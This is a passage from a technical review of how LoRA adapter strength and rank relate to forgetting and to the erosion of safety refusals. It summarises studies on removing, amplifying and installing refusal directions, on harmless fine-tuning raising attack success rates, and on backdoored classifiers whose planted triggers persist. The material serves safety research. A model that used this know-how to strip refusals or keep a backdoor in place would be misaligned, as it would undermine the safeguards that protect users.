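5. Apply this to an adapter. The strongest singular value of γBA is γσ₁(BA), and multiplying the whole adapter by s makes it sγσ₁(BA). Setting this equal to θ̄ gives the critical strength:

 s* = θ̄ / (γσ₁(BA))

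At s = 1, the adapter has its trained strength. A matrix with s* = 3 should gain an intruder only when the adapter reaches three times that strength, while a matrix with s* = 0.5 should already have one at s = 1.

A square matrix has c = 1, so D(z) = φ(z)² and θ̄ = 1/φ(z₀). If the matrix is large, has independent random entries, and is scaled so that its largest singular value is 2, then φ(2) = 1 and θ̄ = 1. An update half as strong as the largest singular value is therefore enough to create an intruder, so the earlier condition was too strict. An adapter whose largest singular value was 0.25 would have a critical strength of 4.

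An actual matrix has finitely many singular values, so φ(z) becomes infinite at σ₁ and the threshold there would be zero. Xie and Alanwar therefore set z₀ slightly above σ₁. Moving z₀ from 0.01% to 3% above σ₁ typically changed θ̄ by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4 in the main language models. The formula has no parameters fitted to adapters, but its predictions depend somewhat on the choice of z₀.

The rank r doesn't appear in the formula, so it can affect the threshold only by changing σ₁(BA) or γ. The update's direction also matters, because an update that lines up with W's strongest singular vectors is not in generic position. Xie and Alanwar built artificial updates of this kind and found no intruders at any strength, presumably because the updates strengthened directions that W already had.

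### Testing the formula on trained adapters

Xie and Alanwar trained 18 adapters on seven models, using ranks 16 and 256 with α = 2r. For each of 9,840 adapted matrices, they multiplied the adapter by each of 25 values of s and recorded the lowest value at which an intruder appeared. The formula's prediction was within a factor of two of this threshold for 82% of the matrices.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds. Using the adapter's median measured threshold as the estimate for every matrix was within a factor of two for 83% of them, although this requires measuring the thresholds first. Replacing θ̄ with the largest singular value of W, as in the rough condition, was within a factor of two for 71%. It also ranked the matrices slightly better than the new formula did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.72 against 0.66.

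The formula is better at identifying which matrices have intruders at the end of training. Given one matrix with an intruder and one without, it ranked the pair correctly 89% of the time on average. The constant guess can't rank them because it gives every matrix the same value.

The prediction was least accurate for matrices with a few isolated, very large singular values. Xie and Alanwar also computed a second prediction that ignores these outliers when choosing z₀. The geometric mean of the two predictions was within a factor of two for 98% of matrices. They chose this combination after seeing the results for their own adapters, so six adapters trained by other people provide a fairer test. On those, the combination was within a factor of two for 99.7% of matrices.

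Real intruders appeared at a lower strength than the original formula predicted, typically by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5. This is partly because trained updates are not quite in generic position, and partly because an adapter has several strong directions, any of which might create the first intruder. Correcting for both removed most of the gap.

Xie and Alanwar then measured perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, while making each adapter stronger or weaker. For a rank-256 mathematics adapter on Llama-3.1-8B, the median threshold was 1.74, and perplexity was 7.2 at the trained strength, 13.7 at twice that strength and 15,562 at four times. For a rank-16 instruction adapter on Qwen2.5-7B, the median threshold was 3.80, and perplexity was only 7.8 at four times the trained strength.

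Across 16 adapters, the strength at which perplexity reached 1.5 times its original value had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with the median threshold. Part of this correlation comes from differences in the size of the adapters' updates. If one adapter's update is half as large as another's but otherwise identical, it needs twice the scaling both to create intruders and to damage the model.

### Mistral and Qwen

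The effects of the same training settings can differ considerably between models. Xie and Alanwar trained rank-256 adapters on MetaMathQA for Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, first with a learning rate of 0.0002 and then with 0.0001.

| Model | Learning rate | Rise in perplexity | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.0002 | 4.71 | 0.534 | 64.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0001 | 1.12 | 0.590 | 68.8% |
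| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0002 | 0.35 | 0.598 | 83.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0001 | 0.14 | 0.596 | 83.0% |

At the higher learning rate, 91% of Mistral's adapted matrices had intruders. The median measured threshold was 0.65, so the trained adapter was about 1.5 times the strength at which an intruder appeared in the typical matrix. Mistral's HellaSwag accuracy fell from 0.626 before fine-tuning to 0.534 after.

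Halving the learning rate raised the median threshold to 1.49 and left 27% of matrices with intruders. It removed about three quarters of the rise in perplexity and recovered a little over half of the lost HellaSwag accuracy. The model did no worse at mathematics, so the higher rate caused a lot of forgetting for no apparent gain.

Qwen gained almost nothing from the lower learning rate because it had forgotten very little at the higher one. Its adapter's strength was less than half the median threshold. The threshold therefore helps explain why a learning rate that is harmless for one model can damage another of similar size.

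Further Mistral runs varied the rank and learning rate separately, with α = 2r throughout.

| Rank | Learning rate | Matrices with intruders |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0002 | 49% |
| 32 | 0.0002 | 61% |
| 64 | 0.0002 | 66% |
| 128 | 0.0002 | 75% |
| 256 | 0.0002 | 91% |
| 256 | 0.0001 | 27% |
| 256 | 0.00005 | 3% |
| 256 | 0.000025 | 0% |

Xie and Alanwar found more intruders at higher ranks, the opposite of what Shuttleworth and colleagues found. This is probably because Xie and Alanwar kept the learning rate fixed, so higher ranks made stronger updates, while Shuttleworth and colleagues lowered the rate as they raised the rank. In the Mistral runs, the adapter's largest singular value rose from 0.72 to 1.14 times the median threshold as rank increased. Halving the learning rate at rank 256 removed more intruders than cutting the rank to 8. At rank 64, switching to rsLoRA scaling raised the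 share of matrices with intruders from 66% to 96%.

### Whether it matters which matrices change

If intruders cause forgetting, strengthening the adapter in matrices that are past their threshold should do more damage than strengthening it elsewhere. Xie and Alanwar tested this with the Mistral adapter at twice its trained strength. They applied the update either only to the matrices that the formula placed above their thresholds or only to the others, with the same total Frobenius norm in both cases. Perplexity rose from 4.9 to 9,340 with the update to the matrices above their thresholds, and to 39 with the update to the others.

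This is strong evidence that the size of an update isn't all that matters. But the Mistral test used an adapter far stronger than anyone would deploy, and the effect was much smaller in the other models. In Qwen, at four times the trained strength, perplexity rose by 4.20 in the first case and 2.69 in the second. The ratio between the two increases was about 1.5 in Llama as well. The two groups of matrices may also differ in ways unrelated to intruders, such as how sensitive the model is to any change in them.

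Xie and Alanwar also used the threshold to cap α separately for each matrix, so that the adapter's largest singular value should be no higher than 0.7θ̄. Estimating that value requires one earlier training run. For Mistral, the cap reduced the rise in perplexity by 62%, from 4.71 to 1.77, and slightly improved performance on the new task. For Qwen, it changed almost nothing, as expected, because the adapter was already well below the threshold.

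A much simpler method, reducing α by the same amount in every matrix to match the average strength under the rule, gave the same results within noise. The benefit therefore came mainly from weakening the whole update, and treating each matrix differently added little. The thresholds did help to choose how much to weaken it. Halving the learning rate, which required no decomposition of the weights, reduced forgetting even more.

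Wi and Park (2026), in *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?*, limit the singular values during training instead. Their method, SCLoRA, writes the adapter as a singular value decomposition and clips its singular values at a chosen quantile of the singular values of W. It reduced forgetting and improved performance on new tasks. Their theory links forgetting to the adapter's Frobenius norm, so it supports using smaller updates but doesn't show that a few strong directions are worse than many weak ones.

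### Why full fine-tuning rarely creates intruders

Full fine-tuning has no limit on rank, so it can make any change that LoRA can, including one with intruders, but in practice its updates are much less concentrated. Xie and Alanwar fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data and found that the updates were spread over roughly 385 directions in Qwen and 345 in Llama, measured by how evenly the squared singular values are distributed. The strongest part of the update outside W's leading directions was typically 0.5% of the threshold in Qwen and 0.8% in Llama.

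This spreading can explain at most part of the difference from LoRA, although Xie and Alanwar attribute the difference to it. An update spread over 385 directions by their measure has a largest singular value of at least 1/√385, or about 5%, of its Frobenius norm. Spreading can therefore weaken the strongest direction by at most a factor of 20 compared with a rank-1 update with the same Frobenius norm, but the Qwen update was about 200 times below the threshold. The rest must come from a smaller overall update, or from changes along directions that were already strong in W.

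This fits the evidence on learning rates, since full fine-tuning generally uses a much lower rate than LoRA. It also suggests that a LoRA adapter could avoid intruder dimensions if its update were smaller, spread over more directions, or aligned with existing ones. The comparisons of Adam and Muon showed that the choice of optimizer can also affect this spread.

### Adapters that use more of their rank

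High-rank adapters often leave much of their rank nearly unused. Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, measured this with effective rank. To compute it, divide each singular value by the sum of them all, so that they form a set of proportions pᵢ, and take

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Effective rank is 1 if the update has a single direction and r if all r singular values are equal. It is less sensitive than stable rank to one dominant direction. The uneven update in the earlier example, with one singular value of 3 and fifteen of about 0.68, has a stable rank of 1.8 but an effective rank of about 13.9.

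Sawada and Goyal trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on a mixture of mathematics, Czech–English translation and instructions in Hausa. When they varied the rank, ordinary LoRA used a smaller share of it at higher ranks, with an effective rank of 145 at rank 256 and 265 at rank 512.

They then added a term to the training loss that rewards more evenly spread updates. The table gives results at rank 896, the maximum for these matrices. Perplexity on the training mixture measures learning, and perplexity on Wikipedia text measures forgetting. Lower is better for both.

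| Method | Effective rank | Perplexity, training mixture | Perplexity, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 361 | 4.77 | 19.6 |
| Small reward for spreading | 668 | 4.38 | 15.3 |
| Larger reward for spreading | 888 | 4.53 | 14.6 |
| Limit on the largest singular value | 583 | 4.40 | 15.7 |

Both rewards improved learning and reduced forgetting. The benefit was smaller at lower ranks. At rank 256, the small reward lowered Wikipedia perplexity by 0.53, but at rank 4 it made almost no difference.

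Norm-bounded LoRA, in the last row, complicates the explanation. It doesn't reward spreading, but it prevents any one direction from becoming too strong and gives nearly the same result as the small reward. Sawada and Goyal acknowledge that the experiments don't separate the effect of higher effective rank from the effect of a limit on size. Either one would also make intruders less likely under Xie and Alanwar's formula.

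Sawada and Goyal question whether intruders explain forgetting. They measured the share of the fine-tuned matrix's total singular value that belonged to directions without a close match in the original matrix. This share was 0.96 for ordinary LoRA and 0.97 with the larger reward, although the second model forgot far less. It was 0.94 after full fine-tuning of the same matrices.

Their measure is quite different from the original cosine test. It counts a direction as new if its cosine with every original direction is below 0.9, and it includes all directions instead of only the ten strongest. Many small rotations of weak directions could therefore produce a high score without any intruders. Still, the result shows that the presence of unfamiliar directions isn't enough to predict forgetting, and their strength probably matters more.

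### When weak updates forget too little

Sometimes the user wants a model to forget. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) took text classifiers with a hidden behavior planted in them, a wrong answer triggered by a particular cue, and fine-tuned them on clean data. Ordinary LoRA usually left the planted behavior almost intact, while full fine-tuning removed more of it in many cases.

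Luong and Chen argue that low-rank adapters failed to overwrite the planted behavior because they were too weak and pointed in unhelpful directions, whereas a common explanation is that they lack the capacity. In their analysis of a simple linear classifier, the planted behavior disappears once the adapter is strong enough relative to the largest singular value of W. Less strength is needed if the update favors the correct answer without also responding to the cue.

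One experiment made a trained LoRA adapter stronger without changing its rank. The planted behavior persisted at moderate strengths, then dropped sharply as strength increased further. Very large increases also reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs. A modified version of LoRA removed the behavior much more reliably. It trained the adapter to rely less on the original weights, kept it away from those weights' main directions, and then scaled it up.

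These experiments suggest that a LoRA update can be too weak to erase behavior the model learned earlier. An update weak enough to preserve refusals may also preserve a hidden flaw. But a planted response to a specific cue in a classifier is very different from refusal in a chat model, so the update strength needed to erase one is a poor guide to the strength needed to erase the other.

### Do intruders weaken refusals?

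The experiments on intruders described so far measured perplexity, pretraining loss, or accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks or earlier tasks, so they don't show whether a model still refuses. *RefusalGuard* argues that generic forgetting does not adequately explain the loss of safety, because as few as ten harmful training examples quickly weakened the internal signals connected with refusal.

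No published study seems to have identified intruders with the cosine test and then checked whether they affect refusals. A few studies have instead examined the singular directions of the update ΔW. These directions are not necessarily intruders, because even the strongest direction in ΔW can be too weak to become a leading direction of W + ΔW.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, come closest to a direct test. They trained LoRA adapters on harmful examples until the models had almost stopped refusing, then removed the two strongest singular directions of each update. For adapters trained briefly on the attention matrices, this restored refusal of harmful requests to 76–100% in four models. Removing two random directions never raised it above 26%.

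The two strongest directions also contain a large share of the update, about 60% of its squared Frobenius norm in one set of Llama-3.1-8B runs. Removing them therefore weakens the update much more than removing two random directions does. Lee and colleagues did not match how much of the update they removed in each case, so the experiment doesn't show whether refusals returned because of the amount removed or the specific directions.

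The repair also worked less well after broader or longer training. On Llama-3.1-8B, it recovered 99% of the original refusals in the basic setup, 74% when the adapters covered more types of matrix, and 35% when training lasted eight passes instead of three. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues spread the update over its available directions. The model still lost its refusals, and removing the top two directions restored none of them. Much of the damage can therefore lie in a few dominant directions, but it doesn't have to.

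*The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for ordinary accuracy. It split corrupted rank-16 adapters into their singular directions and tested groups of them. The leading directions strongly reduced accuracy, an intermediate group improved it, and the weakest had little effect. The paper did not test refusals.

*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) found that the singular values and directions of adapters correlated with how often the model complied with harmful requests. Paul used a classifier on these features to score how far each of 24 Llama-3.2-3B adapters had drifted from a set of normally trained ones. The score had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with harmful compliance. Some of the adapters had been trained on reversed preferences, which rewarded harmful answers, so the training data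 affected both the weights and the behavior. Paul compared the adapters with one another and did not look for new directions in the full weight matrices.

Some indirect evidence suggests that refusals can weaken without many intruders. Xie and Alanwar found intruders in only 1% of the adapted matrices of Llama-3.2-3B after rank-16 training on mathematics with a learning rate of 0.0002. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on harmless tasks with the same learning rate and a smaller scaling factor, and the model became more harmful on average. The two studies used different models, data and lengths of training, so this is only suggestive.

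A direct test would be to train an adapter on harmless data, vary its strength as Xie and Alanwar did, and measure both refusals and perplexity at each strength. If refusals weakened well before any intruders appeared, intruders could not be the main cause. If refusals weakened at about the strength where intruders appeared, the next step would be to shrink the intruders and compare the result with shrinking the rest of the update by an equal amount.

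## Removing, amplifying and installing safety in low-rank weight directions

Some researchers have removed, strengthened or added a few weight directions and measured how refusals changed. These experiments are better evidence of cause than a correlation between an adapter's shape and a model's behavior. They give good evidence that a few directions in each matrix are enough to add safety to a model. They don't show that protecting a few directions is enough to preserve safety through later fine-tuning, or that the directions involved affect only safety.

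### Separating safety from general ability

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for weights in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat that matter for refusing harmful requests but for little else. They estimated how much each weight contributed to the model's behavior on two datasets, one of harmful requests paired with refusals and one of ordinary instructions paired with answers, then selected the weights that were important only for the refusals. They did the same for directions in each weight matrix, using the matrix's outputs on the two datasets.

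The groups they isolated were small, about 3% of the weights or 2.5% of the directions (fewer than 100 of the 4,096 in a matrix). With that 3% of weights removed, the 7B model refused almost none of the harmful test requests. Its average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 0.50, compared with 0.58 originally.

The 3% figure covers only part of what the model needs for refusing, because Wei and colleagues excluded the weights that also mattered for ordinary answers. When they removed the most important weights for refusals without this exclusion, accuracy on the general tests fell to about 0.35. Removing only the most important direction reduced it to 0.38. Some overlap is expected, because a model must understand a request and write a sentence to refuse it. The experiment shows that some weights matter much more for safety than for general ability, while others matter a lot for both.

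Wei and colleagues also tested whether freezing the safety-relevant weights would protect the 7B model during later fine-tuning. They froze different shares of the weights, starting with those most important for safety, and trained the rest on 10, 50 or 100 Alpaca examples. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) after this fine-tuning.

| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
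|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing helped after 10 examples but made little difference after 50 or 100, even with two thirds of the model frozen. The absolute rates may be too high, because Wei and colleagues scored answers by searching them for refusal phrases.

Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism. This is plausible because a frozen matrix W still computes Wx, but its input x depends on earlier weights that may have changed. The model can therefore stop refusing even if the weights that produced its refusals stay unchanged. Wei and colleagues froze individual weights rather than directions, so their result doesn't rule out a defense that restricts the direction of each update, as some constrained adapters do.

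### How few directions carry the safety update

Wei and colleagues studied finished chat models, in which safety training was mixed with other training. In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) did the safety training themselves so they could examine the change it made to the weights. They applied direct preference optimization (DPO) to the pretrained Llama-2-7B, using between 22,500 and 65,600 pairs of better and worse answers, and then decomposed the alignment update, ΔW_align, into its singular directions.

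To find out how many directions the safety behavior needed, they added only the k strongest pieces of the update to the pretrained weights:

W_base + Proj_k(ΔW_align)

Proj_k keeps the part of a matrix whose output lies along the k strongest output directions of ΔW_align. Perin and colleagues call these directions the safety subspace. They measured ASR as the share of 100 harmful requests for which GPT-4o mini gave the model's answer the worst possible safety rating. They then looked for the smallest k that brought the ASR within one percentage point of the fully trained model's.

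Six directions per matrix were enough for the Llama model trained on 65,600 pairs. Three were enough for the Llama model trained on 22,500 pairs and for two Mistral-7B models.

These directions hold only a small part of the update. In the Llama model trained on 65,600 pairs, the ten strongest directions had on average 39% of the update's Frobenius norm, or roughly 15% of its squared norm. Most of DPO's changes were therefore unnecessary for a low ASR, although a model that answered harmful requests with nonsense would also have a low ASR.

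### Overwritten or outweighed

Perin and colleagues then fine-tuned four of the Llama models on GSM8K, the mathematics problems, and measured how prominent the safety subspace remained. Their measure is the share of the total change since pretraining that lies in that subspace:

‖Proj_k(ΔW_align + ΔW_ft)‖ / ‖ΔW_align + ΔW_ft‖

where ΔW_ft is the change made by the later fine-tuning and ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm. The table gives the results for k = 10.

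| Preference pairs | Share before GSM8K | Share after GSM8K | ASR after GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22,500 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 53% |
| 32,800 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 32% |
| 45,000 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 36% |
| 65,600 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 15% |

The models that kept more of their original share generally stayed safer. Perin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning degrades safety by counteracting the strongest directions of the alignment update.

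But the share can fall even if fine-tuning changes nothing in those directions, because any change elsewhere makes the denominator larger. We can check whether this is enough to explain the results. If ΔW_ft is random, unrelated to the safety subspace and 1.5 times as large as ΔW_align, then in a matrix with 4,096 rows the share for the model trained on 65,600 pairs should fall to about 0.22 for k = 10, 0.36 for k = 100 and 0.53 for k = 500. The measured values were 0.22, 0.37 and 0.53.

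The measurements therefore provide no evidence that fine-tuning targeted or reversed the safety directions. It may have outweighed them with changes elsewhere, which would fit the result from freezing weights. The same calculation for the model trained on 22,500 pairs suggests that the fine-tuning update was about 2.4 times as large as the alignment update. Safety may have lasted better after more safety training because the alignment update was larger relative to the fine-tuning update.

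### Amplifying the safety directions

Perin and colleagues used the safety subspace to make models more resistant to fine-tuning. Their method, Low-Rank Extrapolation (LoX), changes the weights after safety training and before anyone fine-tunes the model further:

W_LoX = W_base + ΔW_align + α·Proj_k(ΔW_align)

Here α is an amplification factor, unrelated to LoRA's α. For most models, Perin and colleagues set it to 1.25, which makes the chosen directions 2.25 times as strong as they were after safety training. The method uses only the weights from before and after safety training and requires no further training.

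The next table gives the ASR after fine-tuning on harmless data. Every model had an ASR of zero after its safety training.

| Model | Preference pairs | Fine-tuning data | Without LoX | With LoX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 65,600 | GSM8K | 11% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 65,600 | Alpaca | 32% | 9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 65,600 | Dolly | 52% | 7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 22,500 | GSM8K | 47% | 13% |
| Llama-2-7B | 22,500 | Alpaca | 69% | 56% |
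| Mistral-7B | 65,600 | GSM8K | 22% | 10% |
| Mistral-7B | 65,600 | Alpaca | 69% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 22,500 | GSM8K | 12% | 10% |
| Mistral-7B | 22,500 | Alpaca | 80% | 77% |

LoX helped a lot in the Llama model with the most safety training, but it barely protected Mistral from fine-tuning on Alpaca. The differences of two or three points in the Mistral rows are too small to mean much, because Perin and colleagues' measurements vary by at least four points. They give ASRs of both 11% and 15% for the first Llama model after fine-tuning on GSM8K without LoX.

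The amplified models could still learn new tasks. The first Llama model reached 36.5% accuracy on GSM8K with LoX and 37.1% without it. But amplification had already reduced that model's helpfulness rating from 2.08 to 1.79, on a scale from 1 to 5, before any fine-tuning. Some of its answers to harmful requests were just "No" or "None", and stronger amplification produced meaningless text.

When Perin and colleagues raised the learning rate on GSM8K to 0.0001, the LoX model was no safer than the ordinary one. They think LoX moves the model farther from the boundary between safe and unsafe behavior, so the same fine-tuning no longer pushes it across. A stronger update could still push it across.

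The choice of directions to amplify seems to matter, as well as how far the weights move. Perin and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model on ten examples designed to turn it into an absolutely obedient assistant, which raised the ASR to 84%. When they first amplified the strongest 100 directions with α = 1, the ASR after fine-tuning was only 7%, but when they amplified all of them it was 85%. Amplifying every direction moves the weights farther, so distance alone can't explain the benefit. These figures are averages over three runs, and some settings varied widely between runs. For example, amplifying six directions with α = 1.25 gave ASRs of 12%, 38% and 77%.

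### Adding refusals with rank-1 adapters

If a few directions account for most of the safety behavior, a very small adapter might be enough to install it. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tested this on reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Training such a model to refuse harmful requests often makes it worse at reasoning, a problem known as the safety tax.

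The experiments used three models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, two based on Qwen (7B and 14B) and one on Llama (8B). The safety training data paired harmful requests with a one-sentence thought and a refusal. The experiments compared full fine-tuning with rank-1 adapters on the feedforward layers, which process each token separately. StrongREJECT measured safety, while competition mathematics (AIME), science questions (GPQA) and two sets of programming problems measured reasoning.

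The rank-1 adapters made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did. They kept reasoning close to its original level, while full fine-tuning reduced it substantially. They also caused some losses, for example on programming in the 14B model.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also varied the rank on the 14B model. Rank 1 gave the best tradeoff between safety and reasoning on AIME and was close to the best on GPQA. This comparison is fairer than most rank sweeps because they used the multiplier α/r with α = 16, which should have kept higher ranks from making much stronger updates.

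The comparison with full fine-tuning is less fair, because both methods used the same learning rate (0.00005) and full fine-tuning usually needs a lower one. Full fine-tuning may have changed the weights more than necessary, and a lower rate might have preserved more of the model's reasoning ability. The experiments are stronger evidence that rank 1 is enough to add refusals than that high-rank updates must damage reasoning.

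Each feedforward layer in these models has three matrices. Putting an adapter only on the up-projection, which expands the layer's input into a longer vector, worked as well as adapting all three, and worked better on programming. Adapting only the down-projection, which compresses the vector again, was noticeably worse.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman then restricted the up-projection adapters to 16 of the 14B model's 48 layers. Adapting the middle layers (17–32) gave a better tradeoff than adapting earlier layers (5–20) or later ones (25–40). It matched adapting all 48 layers on AIME and GPQA, and scored slightly lower on programming. So 16 rank-1 updates were enough to add refusals to a 14B model, at least for plain harmful requests. Xue and Mirzasoleiman didn't test jailbreak prompts.

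### When extra rank could do harm

Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain these results with a simplified linear model. It represents the existing ability, such as reasoning, by a matrix Θ_base and the safety task by a matrix Θ_s with rank r_s. The two tasks use inputs from perpendicular subspaces. Training starts from Θ_base and finds a rank-r adapter with the lowest possible loss on the safety task.

1. If r is smaller than r_s, the adapter can't represent the whole safety task. Its loss stays high when r is much smaller than the stable rank of Θ_s.
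2. If r is at least r_s, the adapter uses r_s of its directions to learn the safety task.
3. On safety inputs, Θ_base contributes only noise. Training reduces this noise by using the remaining r − r_s directions to cancel the strongest parts of Θ_base.
4. The model therefore loses some of its existing ability. Apart from a term that becomes negligible when the noise is small, its loss on the original task is at least

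 C(r − r_s) / rank(Θ_base)

C is the loss of a model that always outputs zero. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also derive an upper bound of the same form, with the stable rank of Θ_base in place of its rank. For example, if safety requires one direction, the adapter has rank 9, and Θ_base has a rank of 1,000 and a stable rank of 100, the eight surplus directions raise the loss by between 0.8% and 8% of C.

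In this model, surplus rank does less harm when the existing ability is spread over many directions. Full fine-tuning erases the original task completely.

The theory describes fully converged training, whereas a real run on a few thousand refusals stops long before it has removed every source of noise. The theory also assumes that safety and reasoning use separate inputs, so it can't be evidence that they do.

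In one case, when Xue and Mirzasoleiman added refusals to Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a model without special reasoning training, LoRA did not give a good tradeoff between safety and performance on other tasks. They suggest that following instructions is a simpler ability than reasoning and occupies fewer directions, which would make it more sensitive to surplus rank. But this model was also much smaller than the others, and they tested it on different tasks.

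### Safety adapters for instruction-following models

Results from larger instruction-following models make that explanation less likely. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained three such models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe answers. The table compares full fine-tuning with LoRA on these safety data alone. ASR is measured on WildJailbreak, a separate set of jailbreak prompts.

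| Model | Method | ASR | MT-Bench | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 40.1% | 7.65 | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Full fine-tuning | 0.1% | 6.64 | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA | 7.8% | 7.64 | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 18.3% | 7.43 | 45.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Full fine-tuning | 0.1% | 6.06 | 32.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LoRA | 0.5% | 7.31 | 45.6% |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 56.7% | 6.55 | 10.0% |
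| Mistral-7B | Full fine-tuning | 0.0% | 3.08 | 0.4% |
| Mistral-7B | LoRA | 7.2% | 6.20 | 12.6% |

LoRA removed most of the unsafe answers with little loss of performance in two of the models and a moderate loss in Mistral. The simplicity of instruction following therefore doesn't seem to prevent a safety adapter from preserving it. The failure at 1.5B may have more to do with model size or the choice of tests.

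LoRA's advantage depended on the training method. With DPO instead of supervised training, LoRA left Qwen's ASR at 29.4%, compared with 16.0% for full fine-tuning. Rank had a small effect, which differed from what Xue and Mirzasoleiman found. Very high ranks weakened the gain in safety, while very low ranks reduced general performance somewhat more.

Mou and colleagues found that LoRA's updates had a larger Frobenius norm than those of full fine-tuning in most layers, although they had expected LoRA to preserve general ability by changing the weights less. Compared with full fine-tuning, LoRA shifted the model's internal activations less on harmless prompts and more on jailbreak prompts. A large ΔW can have this effect if ΔWx is small for ordinary inputs.

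They attribute this to LoRA placing safety in a subspace perpendicular to the one the model already uses. To test this, they compared the eight strongest input directions of each update with those of the original matrix. Even in the matrices with the most overlap, the largest cosine was typically below 0.1 for LoRA, while it was generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

The methods do differ here, but this doesn't show that the model has a separate subspace for safety. The largest of more than 10,000 cosines between random directions in 4,096 dimensions would be about 0.06, so the LoRA updates were not much closer to perpendicular than random updates would be. The comparison also covers only eight of the thousands of directions in each matrix, and the model's abilities depend on many of the others.

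An update that is nearly perpendicular to the original singular vectors isn't necessarily harmless either, since intruder dimensions are also nearly perpendicular to them. The activation shifts are better evidence that these adapters interfere little with ordinary behavior. Direct measurements of overlap between safety directions and ordinary fine-tuning updates also give reasons to doubt that a separate safety subspace exists.

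### Whether installed safety lasts

A safety adapter that works immediately after training may stop working after the next round of fine-tuning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured safety just after training. Mou and colleagues trained three safety adapters in succession, each on new types of jailbreak, and Llama's attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell from 18.3% to 1.5%. But the later rounds were more safety training, which is very different from fine-tuning on harmless tasks.

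*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) includes a more relevant test. The researchers removed the refusals from Llama 3 8B Instruct, then trained a rank-64 adapter to make it safe again, using probes as the training signal. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property, here harmfulness, from the model's activations. Some runs used one probe and others used a group of 16. The researchers kept refitting the probes during training so that the model couldn't learn to evade them.

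After merging the adapter into the weights, they trained a new rank-16 adapter on 400 harmless conversations for three passes. They then scored answers to 40 harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more harmful answers. All four probe-trained models they tested lost their safety. The average score rose from 0.09 to 0.83 in one and from 0.08 to 0.91 in another. The original Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its ordinary safety training intact, went from 0.11 to 0.12 after the same fine-tuning.

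The researchers suggest that later fine-tuning overrides the small update that made these models safe, but call this explanation possible and untested. It would fit the Llama-2 results in *LoX*, where safety lasted better when the alignment update was larger relative to the fine-tuning update. But if size is the problem, the problem isn't specific to adapters. The DPO updates in those experiments were spread over thousands of directions, and the models still lost much of their safety after training on Dolly.

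The probe-trained models also differed from the original in how they avoided harm. In the selected models, at most 1% of answers to harmful requests were explicit refusals. Many answers changed the subject, for example by answering a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for a "bomb" of a dish, and others were empty or garbled. Training on 400 ordinary conversations may have led the models to answer directly again. A model that had learned to refuse might have kept more of its safety.

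The starting model may also matter, since it already complied with harmful requests and fine-tuning only had to restore that behavior. Vishnubhotla and colleagues mention a similar idea, that the original model resists alignment, as one proposed explanation for the loss of safety.

Researchers could separate these explanations by training the same refusals into two copies of a model, one with a rank-1 adapter and the other with full fine-tuning, so that both have the same attack success rate (ASR). They could then train both copies on the same harmless data. Repeating this with safety updates of different sizes would show whether the size or the rank of the update affects how much safety training is forgotten.

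Evidence from image generators suggests that how widely safety is spread through a model also matters. In *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark of safety after harmless fine-tuning, methods that erase unsafe content locally were more vulnerable than methods that distribute safety more widely. Among fine-tuning adapters of ranks 4, 8 and 16, higher ranks caused a greater loss of safety. Image generators are too different from chat models for these results to be conclusive, but they are a reason to test how long a small safety adapter lasts before relying on it.

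## Overlap between fine-tuning updates and safety directions

A few directions in each weight matrix can be enough to make a model refuse harmful requests. If later fine-tuning weakens refusals by overwriting those directions, its update should overlap with them more than an unrelated update would. Several groups have measured this overlap and found directions that strongly affect refusals, but little evidence that those directions affect only safety or that harmless fine-tuning changes them in particular.

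### Two measures of overlap

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, started from the alignment update, which is the difference between a chat model's weights and those of the pretrained model behind it. They took its k strongest output directions in each matrix and asked how much of a later fine-tuning update lies along them. Their energy-kept ratio is

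‖PₖΔW‖² / ‖ΔW‖²

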